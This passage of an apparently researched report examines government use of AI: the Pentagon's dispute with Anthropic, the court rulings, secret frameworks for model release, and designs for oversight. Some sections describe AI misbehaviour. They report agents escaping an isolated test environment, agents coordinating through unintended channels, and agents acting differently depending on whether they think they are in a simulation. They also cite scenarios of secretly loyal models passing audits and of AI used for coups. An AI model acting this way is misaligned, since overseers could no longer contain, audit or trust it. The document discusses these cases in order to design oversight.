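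The Pentagon also said the two limits were unnecessary because law and policy already governed surveillance of Americans and the use of autonomous weapons. It also worried about relying on a supplier that might object during a war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defended Hegseth, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

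Anthropic replied that it did not make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It was setting conditions on its own product, and the Pentagon could buy a different one. Smith made a similar point when he said Microsoft was "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to sell. A company's knowledge of how its model fails is a better basis for a limit than its views on foreign policy. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons rested mainly on such knowledge, while his case against mass surveillance was more political.

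The government's case is weakest where it relies on the word "lawful". In secret programmes, officials and government lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and outsiders may not be able to challenge them for years. An "all lawful uses" clause would have covered the NSA's phone-records programme for the nine years before an appeals court ruled against it. A supplier's limit could therefore protect people before the courts learn of a practice or rule on it.

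The democratic objection is strong against a company that wants to approve operations as they happen, and much weaker against one that declines to sell. Anthropic's position lay between the two, because it wanted to keep selling under conditions that would bind the military in wartime. But it could not enforce those conditions itself, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or change or switch off a model already running on the military's systems. If commanders had ignored the limits, Anthropic could have sued or ended the contract, but only if it found out.

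### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. One statute, passed in 2010, covers the department's most sensitive information systems. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, the government more typically gives the label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

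| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Rules the orders and the 2010-law designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |

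The California case produced the fuller account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The company had worked under the same two limits for two years, during which it passed an 18-month security vetting and officials praised Claude. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

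Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that a company that objected to military policy might secretly corrupt a future version. That risk is real in principle, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin found that the only remaining concern was distrust of Anthropic, which came mainly from the company's public statements.

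Lin ruled that the Pentagon could not lawfully call Anthropic a saboteur or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. She did not order the Pentagon to keep Claude, and both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. In April, during the war with Iran, its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the military obtained AI, according to MeriTalk. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He reasoned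 that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the judges disagreed about how closely to examine officials who invoke national security. Lin looked at the officials' motives and found retaliation, while the appeals judges asked mainly whether the officials had enough reason to worry. Under the appeals judges' approach, an agency could probably exclude any supplier that insisted on limits, as long as the agency's lawyers described the limits as an operational risk.

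On 13 October, Anthropic made that argument when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and for now contractors can't use Claude on defence contracts.

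### Replacing Claude

In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's view that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, was saying that Claude had already been replaced with no effect on operations. Both men had an interest in making the change sound easy, and nobody outside has compared the old and new systems' error rates.

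Michael also told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute. He was right, because that model might have failed or fallen behind its rivals. The number of companies approved to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks grew from one to eight during 2026.

Refusal is also less effective when there are more suppliers. Suppose, hypothetically, that each company has a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. The Pentagon would be blocked half the time if it had one supplier, but only once in 256 times if it had eight. Even if each company had a 90% chance of refusing, at least one of the eight would agree about 57% of the time. In reality, companies don't decide independently. Objections can spread between firms, as when employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a refusal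 also creates business for competitors.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval.

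Much of this is sensible, since soldiers shouldn't lose a tool mid-mission because a company has changed its mind, and a government needs to know when a supplier alters a model. But the requirement would also take away a supplier's power to stop serving a customer that was breaking its terms, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. It is less clear whether the requirement also forbids written limits that a company has no technical means to enforce, such as Anthropic's. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two White House advisers. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

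The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". That is too dismissive, since a clear order from the president can matter inside an agency. But nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum, and its ban on "unlawful" surveillance lets the executive decide in secret what is lawful.

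Trump also cancelled the October 2024 memorandum that was the basis for agencies' yearly lists of AI systems. Patel had wanted agencies to publish summaries of those lists. Trump ordered a replacement policy with its own reporting requirements, an updated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex, all within 90 days. The annex is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense. If it contains exceptions to the published rules, a supplier without clearance could agree to "all lawful uses" without knowing what the government took that phrase to cover.

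Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The pressure on suppliers has also changed since 2018, when Google's staff penalised their employer for working with the military. In 2026 the government penalised Anthropic much more heavily for refusing its terms. Anthropic told the California court that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely, but Lin put that down to her temporary order.

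### When refusal restrained the state

| Refusal | What the agency lost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An early contractor for Maven | Palantir built a larger system |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Some storage and AI services for Unit 8200 | The unit moved its data and reportedly planned to use Amazon |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude, in classified and other defence work | The Pentagon adopted models from OpenAI and xAI |

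None of the three refusals is known to have stopped the activity that the company or its staff objected to. The state mostly switched suppliers, and in the first two cases it lost little because others could do the work. Anthropic had more leverage. The Pentagon negotiated with it for three months, kept using Claude through the opening of a war after calling the company a security threat, and missed its own deadline for removing Claude. So a refusal can hurt the state when one company's product is much better or is already built into many systems. That advantage is temporary, and the Pentagon has been reducing it by signing up more suppliers.

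Anthropic's limits on Claude may have restrained the government before the company had to refuse anything. From 2024 until early 2026, the government accepted a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare as a condition of using Claude. It is unclear whether this changed what officials did, because the Pentagon has said it did not want to use Claude for either purpose and Anthropic could not see how the military used it. If the Pentagon was telling the truth, the limits barely constrained it, so it is difficult to explain why it went to such lengths to remove them. It may have cared more about the precedent than about the two uses.

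Refusals have been better at exposing secret work than at stopping it. Google's employees told the public that Google was helping with Maven, and Anthropic's lawsuit made months of private emails and contract terms public. But this exposure depends on companies and staff being willing to object publicly, since a company that signs despite private doubts leaves no public record of them. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the ban would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

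## What the evidence implies for far more capable government AI

Employees and suppliers can restrain a government by refusing to work for it, but only while it needs them. It would need far fewer of them if AI could do most of the work of skilled analysts, planners and operators. No published evidence shows an agency that already runs this way, so researchers can't make a before-and-after comparison like the one they made for the phone-records programme. Claims about how such systems would affect oversight are arguments and forecasts based on smaller cases.

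The most developed forecast is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Forethought's researchers think such systems could let a handful of people take over even an established democracy. They acknowledge that this depends on AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and mostly on armed forces and governments adopting it widely. But an agency that needed fewer people because of AI would be harder to oversee long before anyone attempted a coup.

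### Fewer people to reveal a secret

Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders or reveal them. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. In one of its examples, a project uses AI systems as researchers to develop autonomous weapons, so it employs nobody who might blow the whistle.

With Maven, about 20 people reportedly matched the targeting output of 2,000. Suppose again that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret in any year. Over ten years, the chance of exposure would be about 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. With d at 0.5 and B at 10, as in the earlier example, deterring officials would take a penalty (S) above 23 for the larger programme and above about 1,000 for the smaller one.

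The real drop might be smaller, because the supplier's engineers also learn about a system, and Google's staff found out about Maven even though managers had tried to keep it quiet. It might also be larger, since a leader who needs only 20 people can choose the most loyal ones.

Software can partly make up for the missing witnesses by keeping better records than people do. An AI system can save every instruction it receives, document it opens and answer it gives. With a full log, New Zealand's inspector-general could have established how a foreign partner had used the system hosted by the country's signals agency. But somebody has to turn the logging on, and the FBI's filter kept no record for ten years because nobody had programmed it to. Whoever runs a system can also delete its logs, so logs make exposure more likely only if an independent body holds a copy.

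A secret system might also be exposed by accident. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. One agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for days through channels that nobody had meant them to use. These incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan thought that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute reported their own incidents. A secret agency would have strong reasons not to, but if its AI agent entered someone else's system, the owner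 might notice.

### Abilities the public has not seen

People can object only to what they can imagine an agency doing. Until now, a shortage of analysts has limited how closely agencies could examine the data they collected, so anyone who accepted bulk collection could reasonably assume that nobody would read most of it.

Highly capable AI would undermine that assumption. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. In a country of 60 million people, one million copies working around the clock at human speed could give each resident 24 minutes of skilled attention a day. An agency running them might not need to collect any more messages, and could truthfully describe the change as better analysis of data it already held. Anderson's suggestion that British law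 might have to concentrate on analysis would then be urgent.

It is hard to say whether people would approve of governments using far more capable AI. Respondents in the Turing Institute's study supported using data against terrorism but grew more concerned when they learned of particular practices. Approval might depend on whether a system prevented attacks or wrongly flagged thousands of people, but the public could judge only the results it saw, and the agency would decide which to publish. Forethought lists persuasion among the abilities that a small group could monopolise, so a government might also use AI to persuade people to accept its use of AI.

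### Fewer people who can refuse

One of Forethought's scenarios follows a popular president who deploys AI throughout the executive branch and orders it to put presidential instructions first, with minimal legal checks. Journalists protest and officials resign, but the president replaces the officials with software and the courts let the plan go ahead. Exposure and disapproval change nothing, because the government no longer needs the people who object. The scenario is fictional, and a real government would need years to replace so many staff. Courts and legislators could act in that time.

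Suppliers might gain some of the influence that staff lose. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an article written with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Vinh Nguyen points out that the United States is a customer for technology it did not design and cannot easily give up. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. But the dispute with Anthropic suggests that a supplier's influence fades once rivals qualify.

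Forethought nevertheless wants armed forces to buy AI from several companies. It worries that a model could be secretly loyal to one person, such as the head of the company that trained it, and that a single supplier could spread that loyalty to every military system. Using several suppliers protects a state against a corrupt company but also makes a principled one easier to replace. Legislators could reduce this conflict by setting minimum legal limits for every supplier. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the American memorandum of June 2026 instead rewards companies that impose fewer constraints, at a time when the Pentagon can't independently check what any of them deliver.

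### Secret rules for unreleased models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the outcome a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

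In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In ChinaTechNews' repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve releases by private companies.

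The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that opposes abuses of executive power, had sued for it under freedom of information law. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presented the group's case that the executive was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without a law or any oversight by Congress.

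The government released 132 pages in mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it withheld the remaining 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

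The government did have to give the group an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. So officials were clearing early users, even if they called the process something else. The last record is a draft executive order, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority.

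Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A list of organisations that hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities would show foreign spies where to break in, and the government says the list comes from companies' confidential customer records. If the framework describes the tests, publishing it could let a developer train a model to pass them. The argument for keeping the government's legal authority secret is much weaker, because a spy gains nothing from knowing which law officials rely on.

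The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The article also reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out when they previewed it, so the big companies had read rules that their smaller rivals had not.

Legal commentators disagree about the order behind the framework. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it depends on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it lays the groundwork for a workable system but regrets that it isn't mandatory. A statute could address both complaints because Congress would have to pass binding rules in public.

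The framework is for testing models, but early access also lets officials learn what a model can do before the public does. While the framework's text remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether an agency may use a model in its own operations during early access.

### The cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish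 their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

There is a good case for withholding the details. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first, so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. In this case, though, thousands of organisations have to switch to newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to be still switching in the first half of 2027. Naming an algorithm would show hostile states where to look. The companies also argue that early testing gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

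Withholding the details also caused problems. On the same day, the NSA issued one notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" and another, with two other government bodies, denying that there was any immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research*, describes an "information vacuum" that online speculation filled with fears for banks and much of the internet. Bitcoin's price plunged. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that an unnamed American official eventually told them people did not need to hoard food.

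The most important question for intelligence oversight is who learned of the weaknesses first. The NSA protects American systems, but it also intercepts other people's communications, and a weakness that others haven't fixed could help it read them. Nothing published shows that it has used the weaknesses this way, and it urged organisations to switch faster, which would end any such advantage over new messages. Switching wouldn't protect messages it had already collected, but outsiders don't know whether the weaknesses are serious enough to let anyone read them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also leads the administration's task force on advanced AI, so he oversees both the policy and the agencies that would benefit most from a secret ability.

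The US government has a partial model for handling this conflict. In 2017 the White House published the rules by which officials decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. The individual decisions stay secret, but the public knows officials make them. Similar rules could cover what AI companies tell the government about their models' abilities.

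The public learned of these weaknesses within months because officials needed other people to change their software. Officials could use a new way to analyse intercepted messages without anyone else's cooperation, so they would have no such reason to announce it.

### Powers that end and orders that need approval

Most of the evidence for oversight designs comes from older surveillance systems. It is a better guide to how officials respond to rules than to how highly capable AI would behave.

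Laws with an end date have often forced a debate. Section 215's expiry gave Congress a deadline in 2015, and Section 702's lapse in 2026 would have been a strong sanction if the transition rule had not let collection continue until the following March. An expiry date for a powerful AI system would need stricter terms. The law could require the agency to switch the system off, perhaps after 30 days to finish open cases, and forbid the agency from continuing the same work under another authority. The law would also have to cover trained models, because an agency might delete intercepted messages but keep a model trained on them.

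Legislators could find such a strict rule dangerous to use. An adversary would know the expiry date, and quarrels over unrelated matters could shut the system down, as when a cryptocurrency measure helped stall the renewal of Section 702. If an agency had come to depend on the system for urgent warnings, few members of Congress would dare to let it lapse. The threat of expiry is therefore most credible early on, before the agency has dismissed the people who used to do the work. A law could preserve that threat by requiring the agency to show every year that it could still operate without the system.

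Independent approval before a search or strike also seems to have constrained agencies, which have complained about it. British officers said that warrants for bulk datasets took months, and Dutch ministers eventually weakened the commission that approved intrusive operations. But an approver may hear only one side. The US surveillance court heard no one argue against the phone-records programme, and MI5 gave British judges false evidence about its informant.

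For AI searches, approval would have to apply whenever the software picks out a citizen, even if no analyst typed that person's name. Approving each target in a war would be far harder. Maven's managers speak of 5,000 targets a day. At ten minutes each, outside reviewers would need 833 hours to check them, which would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would also need to be available at any hour, secure and in contact with the front line.

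Reviewers could instead approve the rules in advance, including which kinds of target the software may suggest, how recent the intelligence must be and what error rate is acceptable. They could then individually approve only the riskiest strikes, such as those near schools. A rule requiring a recent satellite image might have saved the school in Minab, if officers had followed it. But when reviewers approve categories, the agency has some discretion over what fits them, as British agencies now do with public datasets.

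### Auditors who test the system themselves

Government lawyers found the FBI's unrecorded searches by sitting beside agents and watching them, without access to the software. Security-cleared engineers who could use a system themselves should find more. The Pentagon currently relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that it build on MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Evaluators would compare a model with human analysts on secret data, repeat the tests for every new version and measure how carefully staff check its output at wartime speed.

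A fictional example, with invented results, shows how this might work. An agency uses a language model to read 30 million intercepted messages a month and name people who may be smuggling weapons parts. The model names 2,000 people, and officers ask for closer surveillance of 300 of them. Three auditors who work for the legislature have their own accounts and run the tests below.

| What the auditors do | What they find |
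|---|---|
| Try all 40 functions that can display a person's messages, then check the log | 3 functions leave no record |
| Read the evidence behind 200 of the 2,000 names, chosen at random | 24 people have no real evidence against them |
| Add fictional people to a test copy, with the same messages in two languages | The model names 14 of 100 Arabic speakers and 2 of 100 English speakers |

The first test would have caught the FBI's filter when the bureau introduced it in 2014. It takes a few days and doesn't require understanding how the model works. The second gives an error rate of 12%. Allowing for sampling error, between about 150 and 330 of the 2,000 people are probably on the list without good reason. The auditors would then check a sample of the 300 separately, to see whether officers had removed the mistakes or accepted them. The third test can show discrimination directly, whereas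 Canada's reviewers could identify only a risk of it from the border agency's patterns.

The same auditors would learn almost nothing about the smugglers the model had missed. If it had missed 20 among a million people, a random sample of 200 would have about a 1 in 250 chance of including one of them. The auditors could plant invented smugglers in the test copy, but the model might find those more easily than real ones, who try to hide.

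Hidden behaviour is harder still to find. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could pass its tests, especially if its developer understood the technology much better than the overseers did. Narayan also reported that some agents that had been told they were in a simulation still treated their environment as simulated after they had reached the real internet. A model's behaviour can depend on how it interprets its situation, so a good test result may not carry over to real work.

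Auditors are also easy to delay or remove. Kane and Chaudhry note that a security clearance takes most of a year, while the leading models change every few months. The Pentagon's testing office lost about half its staff in 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Auditors employed by the legislature would be harder to dismiss, but they would still need the executive to grant them access.

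AI could help a small team of auditors review large volumes of records. Senate staff spent years on six million pages of CIA records, and a model could search that much material for contradictions in days. It would make mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Auditors could limit these errors by accepting only findings that point to a record a person can open and check.

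They would also need a model about as capable as the agency's but from a different supplier, because two copies of the same model may share a flaw or a hidden loyalty. The executive's early access to new models could leave a legislature permanently behind, so Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well and sharing advanced AI with several independent bodies.

### Counts and registers for the public

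Published numbers are more informative when they measure what happens to people. A new menu in the FBI's software could lower ODNI's count of searches, but not its count of Americans whose identities the NSA revealed to other agencies. The fictional agency could publish three such numbers: the number of people its model named, the number whom officers then placed under surveillance, and the number whom the state searched, arrested or refused entry.

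These counts can reduce privacy, because an agency that must report how many citizens it affected has to find out who is a citizen, and may have to investigate people it would otherwise have ignored. Publishing a very small number could also alert a target, although an agency could publish a range instead. For air strikes, the most important number is how many civilians were killed. Armed forces often dispute this number, so independent investigators would have to be able to check it.

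A register of AI uses would let the public know what kinds of activity exist. The index in the Protect Democracy case suggests this is practical, because the government listed 30 secret records by date, length and type without revealing what they contained. A register could similarly have a public entry for each AI use and a classified part that only overseers could read. The Dutch Court of Audit has already named government algorithms and published which requirements some of them failed, though it did not examine the intelligence services.

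However, the index left out the information readers most wanted, such as what the framework requires and which companies take part. Agencies could fill a register with equally uninformative entries. Highly capable AI makes this problem worse, since one general-purpose system could translate, choose targets and assess informants under a single entry called "analysis support". A useful register would therefore list decisions, such as whom to watch or what to strike, and state how AI contributes to each. It would also need an independent official who could move entries from the secret part to the public one. In June, Trump cancelled the agencies' yearly lists, which showed how quickly a register can disappear when it depends on a president's order.

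### People and machines that can say no

The public has relied on leakers, which suggests that official complaint channels have not been enough. Staff who reported the phone-records programme to the intelligence committees would have been telling people who already knew. A protected channel should therefore lead to someone who has not approved the programme. It should also be open to engineers at suppliers as well as officials.

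Britain has seen how useful such testimony can be when the work isn't classified. On 13 October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs immediately put this evidence to current representatives of both companies. The ISC could hold the same kind of session in secret. But whistleblower protection achieves less as fewer people are in a position to speak out, and Forethought predicts such a decline.

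Human officials can refuse criminal orders because they have legal duties of their own. Some lawyers want the same to be true of AI agents. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law place duties directly on AI agents, and that agents in sensitive settings, above all government, be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They fear that governments could replace human officials with "AI henchmen" that would carry out any order. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read the statutes themselves.

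Forethought makes a similar recommendation and shows why the details matter. In one scenario, officials buy military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. When the head of state gives illegal orders, the robots sometimes follow them.

Law-following AI has the same main weakness as "all lawful uses" clauses: the executive often decides what counts as lawful. A law-following system could stop flagrant crimes, like shooting protesters, but would probably do little about programmes that rest on secret legal opinions. It might also refuse a lawful order by mistake in the middle of a battle. And the government could retrain the system to obey unlawful orders, though this would be harder to do unnoticed if a statute required the system to follow the law and independent auditors tested whether it did.

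Someone would also have to learn of an AI system's refusal. A system that contacted a journalist or legislator on its own initiative would look much like the agents that Narayan described, and operators could not easily tell a principled disclosure from a malfunction. It would be safer for the software to automatically send a record of every refusal to an inspector general or commissioner, who could then ask to see the order that prompted it.

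### What legislators have adopted and proposed

European countries have gone furthest in requiring advance approval, through Britain's double lock and Germany's Independent Control Council. Both deal with surveillance, and neither approves military targets.

Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 focused on testing, but by August the Pentagon had not set up the sandbox, evaluation team or governance subcommittee that the act authorised. Kane and Chaudhry think the sandbox and evaluation team could become the basis for independent testing if Congress funded them and moved some of the work outside the department. The act also ordered a defence AI institute at a university, but mainly for training and basic research.

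Before those failures were reported, Nguyen urged Congress to put the June memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and to fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supported the memorandum's emphasis on commanders' accountability but warned that it would work only if the people enforcing it respected checks on their own power. The Pentagon's missed deadlines support that warning. Congress could respond as Deeks suggests, by withholding money for a system until it meets a set standard.

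*Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several correspond to the designs above. The AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model and depends on companies' cooperation. Nobody has to independently verify companies' safety claims, ministers lack the power to halt a dangerous system, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The committee also wanted controls on how companies use their most advanced models internally before release. It proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure an international convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

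The committee focused on companies, and it wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. If ministers adopted its proposals without also strengthening the ISC, a company might have to report a serious incident with its model, while an intelligence agency secretly using the same model would not have to tell the public anything.
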